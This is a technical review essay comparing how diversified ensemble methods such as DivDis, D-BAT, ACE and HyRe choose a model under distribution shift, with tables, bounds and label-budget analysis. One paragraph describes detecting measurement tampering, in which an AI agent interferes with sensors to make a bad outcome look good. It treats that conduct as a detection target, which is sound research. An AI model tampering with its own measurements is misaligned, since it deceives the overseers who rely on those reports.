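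| Seeds only, best of 32 | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| Diversity penalty, best of 8 | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| Diversity penalty, best of 32 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| Diversity penalty, best of 96 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| One informative block in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

Guessing scores 50%, so the seed-only models learned only the digit. Luck cannot explain the diversified models' scores, because each test set has 10,240 collages and the best of 96 models guessing independently at random would be expected to score only about 51.2%.

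No single model could have the four scores in any of the diversified rows. All four test sets contain the same mix of collages, and only the block that determines the label changes. In half of the collages, the digit and the house number point to opposite labels. Whatever a model answers there is right for one test set and wrong for the other. If $A_D$ and $A_H$ are one model's accuracies on the digit and house-number test sets, then

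$$A_D + A_H \le 150\%.$$

The two winners in the 96-model set add up to 180.5%.

The same reasoning limits the average over all four blocks. The best a single model can do is to give the label that most blocks point to. All four blocks agree in one eighth of the collages, three of them agree in half, and the rest are split two against two. The majority answer is therefore right for

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 2 = 2.75$$

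of the four test sets on average, or 68.75%. Every average in the diversified rows is above this limit.

Each winning model did well only on its own block. Teney and colleagues list the scores on every block for each winner from a set of 32. The digit winner scored 95.4% on digits and about 50% on the other blocks. The house-number winner scored 79.3% on its own block and between 51.0% and 52.2% on the others. The four winning scores average 75.8%, but the highest average across blocks for any one of these models is 61.4%, slightly below the 62.7% in the seed-only row.

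The experiment was meant to test whether the set covers all four features, so this does not count against the method. If the house number is the relevant feature, a user who finds the right model gets about 80% accuracy instead of 50%. But a user who picks at random is unlikely to find it, because more of the models rely on the digit or the clothing than on the other two blocks.

### When the ensemble beats the best member

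Rubinstein and colleagues start from D-BAT's disagreement penalty, which normally needs separate unlabelled data and a comparison between every pair of models. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), makes the models disagree on hard training images instead. If $\ell_n$ is the loss of the models' averaged prediction on image $n$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the mean of that loss over the batch, the penalty on image $n$ has the weight

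$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}}.$$

An image twice as hard as the average has a weight of 4/2² = 1 early in training, when the mean loss is 2, and 1/0.5² = 4 later, when the mean loss has fallen to 0.5. The pressure to disagree therefore grows as the models become reliable enough to show which images are hard. To save computation, the method applies the penalty to one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

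The paper evaluates the trained set in three ways: oracle selection, an ensemble that averages the members' output scores, and a "uniform soup" that averages their weights to make one new network. The ensemble and the soup are fixed predictors that need no labels to choose a member. Oracle selection chooses a member separately for each test set, so a row of oracle scores may come from several different models.

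On ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 artistic renditions of familiar objects, a single ordinary model scored 44.7%. With five models, the SED ensemble scored 48.7% and the soup scored 46.1%. With fifty, the ensemble scored 53.8% and the soup scored 46.5%, so the ensemble's lead grew from 2.6 points to 7.3.

Ordinary models trained with different hyperparameters had the highest oracle score of any set of five, at 45.4%. The five-model SED ensemble scored at least 3.3 points higher than its best member. As on BAR, a table with only oracle scores would not have shown the method's main benefit.

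Combining models probably works well here because the members make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. It would help less if only one member had learned the intended rule and the rest followed a shortcut. On the collages, for example, an average would mix one useful specialist with many models that do no better than chance.

### D-BAT reports a selected model

Pagliardini and colleagues' main table for D-BAT has separate columns for an individual model and an ensemble of two. The individual model is whichever of the ensemble's two models has the higher validation accuracy, so its score is a selected score. Rubinstein and colleagues nevertheless cite D-BAT as an example of oracle selection.

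The chosen D-BAT model scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and the ensemble 87.5%. On Camelyon17, with unlabelled images from the test hospital available in training, the chosen model scored 93.1% and the ensemble 91.9%. The ensemble scored higher on Office-Home, with 52.7% against 51.1% for the chosen model. This difference between datasets may be because the weaker model on the first two relies on a shortcut and lowers the ensemble's accuracy, while Office-Home has no single dominant shortcut. The paper gives no ensemble scores for its three synthetic datasets. Its charts of accuracy against ensemble size on Waterbirds and Office-Home show ensembles, so they are not comparable with the individual-model column.

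Labels made the selection much easier. In the synthetic datasets, the shortcut is randomised in the validation images, just as it is in the test images. The Waterbirds validation set has the same even mix of backgrounds as the test set, and the Office-Home validation images come from the test domain itself. Camelyon17 is the exception, because its validation labels come from a different hospital than the test images. On Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17, the same labels were also used to set the strength of the disagreement penalty.

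We can't calculate the exact selection gap because the table omits the rejected model, but the gap must be close to zero on the synthetic datasets. D-BAT's first model comes from ordinary training, which scored 50.0% on M/C-Dominoes, and the selected model scored 73.3%. A validation set of any reasonable size with the shortcut randomised would distinguish two such models almost every time. The selected model's shortfall from 100% therefore comes mostly from training.

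Rubinstein and colleagues list DivDis as a precedent for oracle selection too, although Lee and colleagues usually pick the head with 16 target labels.

### ACE: what the unsupervised selection selects

Daniels and colleagues build ACE around the mix rate, which is the share of target examples on which the intended and the spurious label differ. The user sets a lower bound on this rate. For each batch of $N$ unlabelled target examples, the algorithm ranks the examples by how probable it is that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1. It keeps the top $k = \lfloor N\bar{r} \rfloor$, where $\bar{r}$ is the bound for that pair of answers, and trains the heads to give those answers with full confidence. It then does the same for the opposite pair. In simplified form, the loss on target data is

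$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-m^{(0,1)}\big(\log p_1^{(0)} + \log p_2^{(1)}\big) - m^{(1,0)}\big(\log p_1^{(1)} + \log p_2^{(0)}\big)\Big],$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first head gives to label 0, and each $m$ is 1 for the examples kept for that pair and 0 for the rest. With 64 images and a bound of 0.25 for each pair, the loss pushes the heads apart on 16 images in one direction and on 16 in the other. It leaves the remaining 32 alone.

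This connects to the dispute between DivDis and D-BAT over how to measure difference. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers reaches the lowest possible D-BAT penalty only if the mix rate is 1, meaning the two labels always conflict. For DivDis, the mix rate must equal the rate that independent labels would produce, which is 0.5 when both labels are balanced. ACE only requires that the bounds not exceed the true rates. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since ordinary training also meets it and still tends to learn only one rule.

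They tested the methods on six datasets with complete spurious correlations, including Waterbirds-CC and versions of CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC, and varied the mix rate. ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its bound on the mix rate held and was fairly close to the true rate. The paper presents most of these results as charts but gives exact figures for standard Waterbirds, where some source examples break the correlation. "ACE 0.1" and "ACE 0.5" are versions with different bounds.

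| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

The bird and background scores come from different heads, and Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match heads to concepts. The 92.8% for ACE 0.5 is therefore an oracle score for anyone who wants a bird classifier.

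Half of the test images show a bird on the "wrong" background, and on those images a head that predicts the background correctly gets the bird wrong. A head with 90.7% background accuracy must therefore have a bird accuracy between 40.7% and 59.3%. A random choice between the two heads would score about 67% to 76% on average, 17 to 26 points below the oracle score. The corresponding difference on PACS was only 1.3 points.

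In ACE's abstract, "principled unsupervised model selection" refers to choosing hyperparameters and when to stop training, rather than choosing a head. Daniels and colleagues make these choices by adding the loss on labelled source validation data to the ACE loss on unlabelled target validation data. In their experiments, this total tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly. But if both pairs of answers have the same bound, swapping the two heads leaves the total unchanged, so it cannot be used to tell which head is the bird classifier.

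One can also use the total loss to choose a bound, by trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that does not make the validation loss much worse. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that they knew the true mix rate and the test results when they set the cut-off for "much worse". This choice matters because the worst-group accuracies of ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5 differ by 17 points.

Differences in tuning may also explain D-BAT's poor result. It scored 60.2% here, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points, but 88.7% in its developers' own experiments. Those developers, Pagliardini and colleagues, tuned the disagreement weight on labelled validation data with mixed backgrounds and chose 0.0001. Daniels and colleagues used no target labels for tuning and carried over the weight they list for Waterbirds-CC, 0.15. Training length and other settings also differed, so it is unclear how much of the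 28-point difference comes from the weight.

In one experiment, ACE identifies the right head without target labels. The task is to detect measurement tampering, where an AI agent makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the sensors that report on it. One head should learn what the sensors show and the other whether the outcome was really good. The agent tampers only when the outcome is bad, so when the heads disagree, the correct head is the one that predicts a bad outcome. Daniels and colleagues include only this direction of disagreement in the loss, so they know in advance which head to keep.

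On one of the two tampering datasets, ACE came within 0.01 of the best specialised method, which had an area under the ROC curve of 0.985. On the other, ACE scored below the specialised method's 0.961 but above DivDis. These selected scores use no target labels, but they depend on knowing how tampering works.

### Whether the maximum is a fair score to report

Teney and colleagues defend reporting the best model's accuracy because they treat selection as a separate problem. That accuracy is what a perfect selection method would achieve, whether or not one exists yet. They add that anyone selecting models by accuracy in a real application would use separate shifted data, never the test set.

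*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a review of methods for datasets such as PACS, takes the opposing view. According to Teney and colleagues, it considers choosing a model as hard as fitting one, and recommends that a method come with a selection strategy. It also found that existing methods lost their advantage over ordinary training when researchers could not tune them on the test domain.

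Teney and colleagues cite that last finding in their own defence. They argue that methods that fail to improve test scores rarely get published, so the published scores of single-model methods also reflect selection on test data, only less openly. This is a fair point about the rival methods, but it suggests that both sets of scores are too high and does not show that a user would get 84.2% on PACS.

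Their own comparison shows how much the choice of score matters. DecAug, the best of the six published methods they list for PACS, scored 82.4%. The best of 64 diversified models beats it by 1.8 points, while a random one beats it by only 0.5. The best of 64 ordinary models, at 82.9%, also beats all six methods, so picking the best model with test labels is enough to come first in that comparison without any new training method.

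The claim that training and selection are completely separate is also too strong, because training determines how hard selection is. Adding a model to a set cannot lower the best score, but it can make a good model harder to find. On BAR, increasing the set from 8 to 64 diversified models raised the best score from 66.8 to 67.1 and lowered the mean from 64.9 to 64.4. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but the larger set would look better in an evaluation that reports only the best score.

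The maximum is also an upper bound only for users who pick a single member, as the SED ensemble's higher score on ImageNet-R shows.

The defence holds for claims about which models training has put into the set. The best scores on the collages show that the diversity penalty produces models that read the house number and that 32 different seeds do not. Showing this doesn't require a selection rule, as long as the baseline gets the same number of models and the same access to test labels. A claim about the accuracy a user will get, or about beating methods that train one model, does require one. Teney and colleagues make the second kind of claim when they call their results on BAR and PACS state of the art. The mean score gives that claim some support on PACS. On BAR the mean is 64.4%, which is 1.4 points above the 63.0% of an earlier method, Learning from Failure, whose standard deviation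 is 2.8 points.

Daniels and colleagues agree with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz about tuning, and cite their review when criticising earlier work that used target labels to choose hyperparameters. To meet the same standard when choosing a head, they would need a rule that doesn't use target labels. They have such a rule in the tampering experiment, but on Waterbirds they have none for telling the bird head from the background head.

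## Choosing a head with a few target labels

A few labelled target photographs can separate a bird classifier from a background classifier. On a picture of a waterbird over land the two give different answers, and the true label shows which one is right. DivDis chooses its head this way. After training, Lee and colleagues calculate how far apart the heads' predictions are on every unlabelled target example $x$:

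$$D(x) = \sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|.$$

They sort the examples by $D(x)$, obtain labels for the top $m$, and keep the head that is most accurate on those labels. They call this active querying.

With two heads and two classes, $f_i(x)$ can be the probability that head $i$ assigns to "waterbird". If the heads assign a picture 0.95 and 0.10, $D(x)$ is 1.7, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. If they assign it 0.95 and 0.90, $D(x)$ is 0.1 and the picture ranks near the bottom of the list. When the heads predict different classes, exactly one is right, so each label adds one correct prediction to one head's count. After sixteen labels the counts can be tied, and the published algorithm has no rule for breaking ties.

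The simpler alternative is to label $m$ target examples at random. Lee and colleagues expect this to need more labels, because a random sample includes pictures on which the heads agree, and those say nothing about which head is better. Random labelling does have a practical advantage, which is that people can label the examples before training starts. Those labels also remain usable if someone retrains the network, whereas new heads produce a new ranking and may need new labels. (A third option, looking at which part of the image each head responds to, needs no target labels.)

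Lee and colleagues argue that using target labels to choose a head is fair to methods that train a single model, because those methods already use labelled target data to tune their hyperparameters.

### What the selected heads score

DivDis uses two heads and 16 actively chosen labels by default. The table compares it with ordinary training on the tasks with a complete spurious correlation. The DivDis figures are selected scores.

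| Task (label / spurious feature) | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | DivDis, average | DivDis, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird / background) | 60.5 | 7.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC (open mouth / lipstick) | 70.9 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC (attractive / smiling) | 73.1 | 41.1 | 79.5 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 87.0 | 71.9 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
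| CelebA-CC (heavy makeup / big lips) | 63.9 | 23.0 | 84.8 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC (entailment / negation) | 53.2 | 22.8 | 79.9 | 71.5 |

DivDis does better than ordinary training on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. On the wavy-hair task it does worse on both measures.

Selection alone does not produce these gains. Lee and colleagues also trained two ordinary networks on Waterbirds-CC and applied the same selection step to them. The selected network had a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 34.8% for the two networks combined and 82.4% for DivDis. Both ordinary networks had presumably learned the background, so there was no good bird classifier to select. (A single ordinary network scored 7.0% on this task in the paper's main results, and the paper does not explain why two of them scored so much higher.)

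The gains are smaller where the shift arose naturally. On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled target data. The chest X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the affected patients already had a drain in place, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.717 to 0.737.

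On MNIST-CIFAR, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random labelling needed about 32.

### Four labels against 128

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, trains an ordinary network and then uses target labels to retrain only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Lee and colleagues compared DFR with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, using budgets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labelled target examples. They also tested ordinary training with the same number of minority examples added to the source data.

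DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both alternatives with 128 labels. Even with randomly chosen examples, it needed far fewer labels than the alternatives, so its ranking of examples cannot be the main reason for its advantage. DivDis uses its labels to choose between two trained classifiers, whereas DFR has to fit a whole layer of weights.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. DivDis, unlike DFR, had already trained on unlabelled target images with mixed backgrounds. However, building DFR's balanced set requires knowing the group of every example, which DivDis does not need. Retraining the last layer of the DivDis network on the same labels would show how much of the difference comes from the unlabelled images and how much from selection.

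Once selection reliably finds the best head, more labels cannot raise the score, but retraining can keep improving. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern for a related method, HyRe, which weights the heads of an ensemble by their accuracy on a few target labels. With 4 and 8 labels on Camelyon17, HyRe beat fine-tuning the network, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew towards 32.

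### "As long as the best head is selected"

Lee and colleagues state that their selection strategies all perform equally well "as long as the best head is selected", which is true by definition. A user needs to know how often a strategy selects that head with the labels available. The paper does not report this or the test scores of the rejected heads.

The tables give results such as 82.4 ± 1.9 without identifying the second number as a standard deviation or a standard error, or giving the number of runs. The only mention of seeds is in a chart of hyperparameter settings for CelebA, which averages over three seeds. If the ± covers repeated training runs, it reflects any wrong choices of head in those runs. It would not show how much the result depends on which random examples were labeled, unless each run also drew new ones.

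The selection gap in the reported runs was probably zero. If the rejected head on Waterbirds-CC performed like an ordinarily trained model, its worst-group accuracy was about 7%. Choosing it in one of three runs would have lowered an average of 82.4% to about 57%, with a spread of tens of points across runs.

The wavy-hair task is harder to interpret. DivDis had an average accuracy of 80.6%, 6.4 points below ordinary training. Perhaps neither head learned the rule that ordinary training finds, or one did but the other was selected using the 16 labels. The small spread of 0.4 points makes an occasional wrong pick unlikely, but the same wrong pick could have been made in every run. The oracle score would show whether training or selection failed.

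### How many random labels guarantee the right choice

Lee and colleagues give a guarantee for the case where the labeled target points are chosen at random. Let $l_1 \le l_2 \le \dots \le l_N$ be the heads' true error rates on the target distribution, and let $\Delta = l_2 - l_1$ be the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads. The user sees only the heads' error rates on $m$ labeled points.

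For selection to fail, some worse head must look at least as good as the best one. Their true error rates are at least $\Delta$ apart, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by $\Delta/2$ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that one estimate is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ to $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. Setting $\epsilon = \Delta/2$ and adding up the chances for all $N$ heads gives

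$$P(\text{wrong head}) \le 2N e^{-m\Delta^2/2}.$$

If the user accepts a failure probability of $\delta$, solving for $m$ gives the number of labels:

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

(The printed proof calls failure a superset of the event that some estimate is off by $\Delta/2$. It should say subset, and the result is unaffected.)

The table shows the number of labels this formula requires for 95% confidence.

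| Difference between the best two heads | 2 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 36 | 63 |
| 25 points | 141 | 252 |
| 10 points | 877 | 1,570 |

Increasing the number of heads from 2 to 64 less than doubles the number of labels needed, but detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many. With 16 random labels, the formula guarantees 95% confidence in choosing the better of two heads only if they differ by at least 74 points.

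In practice far fewer labels are enough. One reason is that the proof treats each head's estimate separately, although all the heads face the same examples. For two heads, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between their scores gives

$$P(\text{wrong head}) \le e^{-m\Delta^2/2},$$

which lowers the requirement from 36 labels to 24 at a difference of 50 points, and from 877 to 600 at 10 points.

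Even these numbers are conservative, because the inequality must hold for every possible pair of heads. Suppose one head classifies birds perfectly, the other classifies backgrounds perfectly, and half the birds in the target data have the wrong background. The bird head is right whenever the two disagree, so the background head is chosen only if the sample contains no disagreements and a random tie-break then favors it. With labels for four randomly chosen target examples, the probability of this is about 3%.

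The guarantee also assumes random labels. DivDis's default labels come from the top of a ranking, so the formula does not apply to them.

### Why confusing two close heads costs little

It takes hundreds of labels to reliably distinguish two heads that are 10 points apart, but picking the wrong one costs only 10 points. The expected selection gap for two heads is the difference between them multiplied by the chance of a wrong pick:

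$$E[G] = \Delta \cdot P(\text{wrong head}) \le \Delta\, e^{-m\Delta^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side is small when the heads are close, because little is at stake, and also when they are far apart, because mistakes are rare. Setting its derivative to zero gives a maximum at $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{m}$, so

$$E[G] \le \frac{e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{m}} \approx \frac{0.61}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

At 16 labels, the limit is about 15 points for heads that are 25 points apart. It drops to 7.6 points at 64 labels and 5.4 at 128.

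The typical loss is much smaller than this limit. The next table assumes labels for 16 randomly chosen target examples, two heads that disagree on half of the target data, and a coin toss to break ties.

| Difference between the heads | Chance of picking the worse head | Expected gap | Upper limit from the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 39% | 1.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 points | 28% | 2.8 points | 9.2 points |
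| 25 points | 7% | 1.7 points | 15.2 points |
| 50 points | under 0.01% | under 0.1 points | 6.8 points |

For such heads, the expected gap never rises much above 3 points, however much they differ. A paper that reports only how often its procedure found the best head could make selection look worse than it is, since a procedure can miss the best head four times in ten and still lose less than 2 points on average. These figures are for average accuracy, though, and two heads with similar average accuracy may differ widely in worst-group accuracy.

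### Labelling only the disagreements

Let $d$ be the share of target examples on which two heads disagree, and let $p$ be the share of those disagreements on which the better head is right. For a two-class task, the difference in accuracy is

$$\Delta = d\,(2p - 1).$$

If the better head is right on 90% of disagreements and the heads disagree on 10% of the data, the difference in accuracy is 8 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, being 95% sure of choosing the better head would take 1,370 random labels, but about 40 would be enough in practice. Only about four of those 40 would fall on disagreements.

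The heads' own predictions show where they disagree, so finding these examples costs no labels. One label on a randomly chosen disagreement picks the better head with probability 0.90. With three labels, the better head wins if it is right on at least two:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

Adding only a second label leaves the overall chance of success at 0.90, because the result is a tie if the two labels contradict each other.

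Three labels chosen at random from the target data would pick the better head only 61% of the time. If the heads disagreed on half of the data, they would pick it 86% of the time. Labelling examples on which the heads disagree helps most when the heads mostly agree. If DivDis makes two heads independent and their predictions are balanced between two classes, the heads disagree on half of the examples, so random labelling wastes only about half of its labels.

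This makes the MNIST-CIFAR result, where DivDis scores over 75%, look slightly better than expected. Suppose the photograph head is right on 75% of the images and the digit head on 50%, with independent errors. They disagree on half of the images, and the photograph head is right on three quarters of those. Labeling 32 random images would then identify the photograph head as the better one about 98% of the time, in line with the reported result. Labeling one randomly chosen disagreement would identify it only 75% of the time, but Lee and colleagues found that one top-ranked label was enough. The photograph head may be more accurate where it is more confident, in which case the top-ranked images would be better evidence than an average disagreement.

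### When the top of the ranking misleads

The highest-ranked examples can also be worse evidence of which head is better than an average disagreement. Suppose heads A and B disagree on 1,000 examples. Head B is right on 70% of the 100 examples with the largest differences, and head A is right on 80% of the other 900. Head A is therefore better overall, since it is right on 75% of the disagreements. Yet 16 labels from the top 100 would select head B about 95% of the time, and 64 would do so almost always. Labeling more examples at random would correct this mistake.

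The top examples may also be hard for people to label. When one head is certain that a picture shows a waterbird and the other is certain that it shows a landbird, the picture may contain two birds, or only part of one. If annotators mislabel one in ten of these pictures, the chance of success in the earlier example falls from 0.90 to 0.82 with one label, and from 0.97 to 0.91 with three.

With many heads, the ranking can make it hard to find a good head that disagrees with all the others. If $k$ of $N$ confident heads choose one class and the rest choose the other, $k(N-k)$ pairs disagree. For 20 heads, an even split gives 100 disagreeing pairs, but a picture on which one head contradicts the other 19 gives only 19. If only that head learned the intended rule, the pictures that would identify it rank far down the list.

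*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how often such problems matter. It compares several ways of choosing which examples to label, using over 3,500 trained models on 26 image and text tasks, many with a shift between training and test data. It measures regret, which is the selection gap. One method labels the examples on which the models disagree most and keeps the model with the fewest errors, much as DivDis does. Over the first 100 labels, this method had lower total regret than random labelling on 12 of the 26 tasks and higher total regret on the other 14.

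The paper's own method, CODA, keeps a running estimate of how often each model confuses each class with each other class. It starts from the combined predictions of all the models, then repeatedly selects the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. More than half of the time, the model it chose was within one point of the best model after fewer than 25 labels. CODA had the lowest regret of six procedures on 18 tasks.

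The next table shows the average selection gap over the first 100 labels on five of the tasks, in percentage points.

| Task | Random | Largest disagreement | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Objects, from clip art to sketches | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 22.3 |

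On Camelyon17, the model chosen by disagreement labelling was 3.5 points below the best after 50 labels and 3.3 points below after 100. The model chosen by random labelling was only 0.5 points below after either number of labels. The gap at 50 labels was the same in all five runs of disagreement labelling, which looks like the systematic error in the example with heads A and B.

CODA's failure on CoLA was much larger. Its choice was 0.4 points below the best model after 50 labels, but 56 points below after 100, because it had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same label. Kay and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced classes combined with biased models.

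These candidates were mostly ordinary models and training checkpoints, with no penalty to make them disagree, so the results may not carry over to DivDis heads. CODA could have particular trouble with diversified heads because it starts from the models' consensus. If most heads follow the shortcut, the consensus does too, and the first labels have to correct for that.

Disagreement labelling is still attractive for choosing between two very different heads with only a few labels. A cautious user could also label some random examples and check whether the same head does better on both samples.

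### The best head on average and the best for the worst group

DivDis selects a head by its accuracy on the labelled examples, but its main results are worst-group accuracies. The best head by one measure may not be the best by the other. In the earlier example, the first head scored 80% on average but 40% on its worst group, while the second scored 75% and 70%. Adding random labels doesn't fix this, because with enough of them DivDis will select the first head for its higher average accuracy. Labelling only examples on which the heads disagree can change how much each group counts, but it doesn't guarantee that the worst group counts enough.

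Kay and colleagues found a similar case on CivilComments, where the model with the best overall accuracy correctly classified 98% of the majority class but only 54% of the minority class. A selection method would have to choose this model to get a selection gap of zero on that task.

To choose a head by its worst-group accuracy, a user needs to know which group each labelled example belongs to and needs enough examples from every group. If sixteen labels are spread evenly over the four Waterbirds groups, each group has four, so its measured accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The lowest of the four measurements is a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. This matters little when one head follows the background and fails badly on two of the groups, as probably happened on Waterbirds-CC, but it matters more when both heads have learned something useful.

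Nishikawa-Toomey and Kirsch (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, study the related problem of choosing which examples to label for training. They find that standard methods can fail when the deployment data differ from the pool of examples available for labelling. Their alternative chooses examples with the aim of performing well in every subpopulation, and it improved accuracy across subpopulations in their experiments.

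### Weighting the heads instead of choosing one

With many heads and few labels, several heads often have the same or nearly the same number of errors, and keeping only one makes the result depend on luck. HyRe keeps them all and gives head $k$ the weight

$$w_k \propto e^{-L_k/\tau},$$

where $L_k$ is the number of labelled examples the head gets wrong and $\tau$ is a temperature that the user sets. At the default $\tau = 1$, each additional error multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37. At a very low temperature, almost all the weight goes to the heads with the fewest errors, which is close to DivDis's rule.

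Lee, Williams and colleagues tested both settings on reward models, which predict people's preferences between two answers. They used 100 heads and averaged accuracy over ten sets of comparisons.

| | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-hard selection ($\tau = 0.01$) | 92.88 | 93.06 | 92.87 | 92.90 |
| Default weighting ($\tau = 1$) | 92.73 | 93.12 | 93.44 | 93.72 |

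Near-hard selection improved very little when the number of labels rose from 1 to 20. With one label, all the heads that got it right share the weight equally, so the prediction is still an average over many heads. With more labels, fewer heads tie for the best score, and the loss from averaging fewer heads probably roughly cancels the gain from choosing better ones. The default weighting loses less of the benefit of averaging.

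How the examples were chosen made little difference in these experiments. With one label, random choice scored 85.3%, while the two active criteria scored about 84.3%, slightly below the 84.4% that the heads scored with no labels. With 20 labels, the active criteria scored 88.6% and random choice scored 88.0%. Lee, Williams and colleagues warn that one of their criteria, which picks the examples where the weighted prediction is least certain, can keep selecting examples that would stay uncertain however many labels were collected.

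The HyRe paper also reports oracle scores for the best single head, so HyRe, a usable procedure, can be compared with the oracle. For three reward models on the RewardBench benchmark, HyRe with ten labels per data set scored 87.2%, 89.7% and 95.0%, while the best single heads scored 88.6%, 91.8% and 96.4%. These differences of 1.4 to 2.1 points are not pure selection gaps, because HyRe combines the heads instead of selecting one.

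HyRe's heads differ only in their random starting points and the fixed random networks added to their outputs. HyRe does not penalise them for agreeing on target data. On Camelyon17, using target labels to weight the heads raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, while DivDis reached 90.4% after training on unlabelled target images. On four other data sets with natural shifts, including CivilComments, weighting with labels did no better than equal weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the heads did not cover the behaviour those data sets required.

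## Choosing a head without target labels

A hospital that wants to use a tumour classifier may have thousands of tissue images but no diagnoses for them. Its staff still have the labelled source data, the unlabelled target images and the trained heads. Under a complete spurious correlation, that is not enough to choose the right head reliably. With the cow and camel photographs, the argument runs as follows:

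1. An animal head and a background head both fit every source label.
2. Either head could be the intended function, because whoever labelled the photographs may have meant the animal or the place.
3. The source photographs, their labels and the unlabelled target photographs are the same in both cases. Only the missing target labels differ.
4. A selection rule that uses nothing else therefore picks the animal head with the same probability $p$ in both cases.

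The rule is right with probability $p$ if the labels mean the animal and $1-p$ if they mean the place. These add up to 1, so in at least one case the rule is right at most half the time. With $N$ heads that could each be the intended function, the rule is right with probability at most $1/N$ in at least one case.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose the intended head is always right and the two heads disagree on a share $d$ of the target data. The selected score is then

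$$S_{\text{animal}} = 1-(1-p)\,d \qquad \text{or} \qquad S_{\text{place}} = 1-p\,d.$$

The average of the two is $1-d/2$ for every value of $p$. This is also the mean-head score, and a random choice achieves it in both cases. If the heads disagree on half of the data, the random choice scores 75%. A rule that always takes the simpler head scores 100% if the simpler feature is the intended one and 50% if it is a shortcut. Most people who train diversified heads do so because they suspect a shortcut, and if they are right, always taking the simpler head scores 25 points lower than choosing at random.

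A label-free choice can still succeed, but only if it relies on information or an assumption from outside the data. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) makes the same point about estimating error, which it calls "fundamentally impossible without assumptions".

In practice the first premise may hold only approximately, so one head may have a slightly lower source error and still be the wrong choice. In a toy problem from Lee and colleagues, the inputs are points on a plane, and either coordinate predicts the source labels. In one version, they added noise to the coordinate that determines the target labels, so the intended rule made some errors on the source data and the unintended rule made none. DivDis found both rules, but choosing the head with the lowest source error would have selected the unintended one.

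The share of target examples that a head assigns to each label can also help in choosing a head. If half of the target birds are waterbirds, a head that labels 80% of them as waterbirds is suspect. This is little help in choosing between DivDis heads, because the training objective can already push every head towards the label share that the user sets.

### Looking at what each head responds to

Lee and colleagues propose inspecting the heads with Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. It makes a heatmap of the image regions that raise a class score $y$. A late layer of the network produces several grids of activations, $A^k$, and Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average effect on the score:

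$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a grid. All DivDis heads share the same grids, because only the last layer differs between them. Their heatmaps therefore show how each head weights the same set of detected features.

The demonstration used one randomly chosen source image from MNIST-CIFAR. Both heads gave it the same label, but one head's heatmap covered the digit and the other's covered the photograph. Lee and colleagues knew that the photograph determines the target label, so they could choose the latter head from this image alone. They were the only judges, so the demonstration doesn't show how often other people would choose correctly. It also saved very little labelling, since one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head on the same data.

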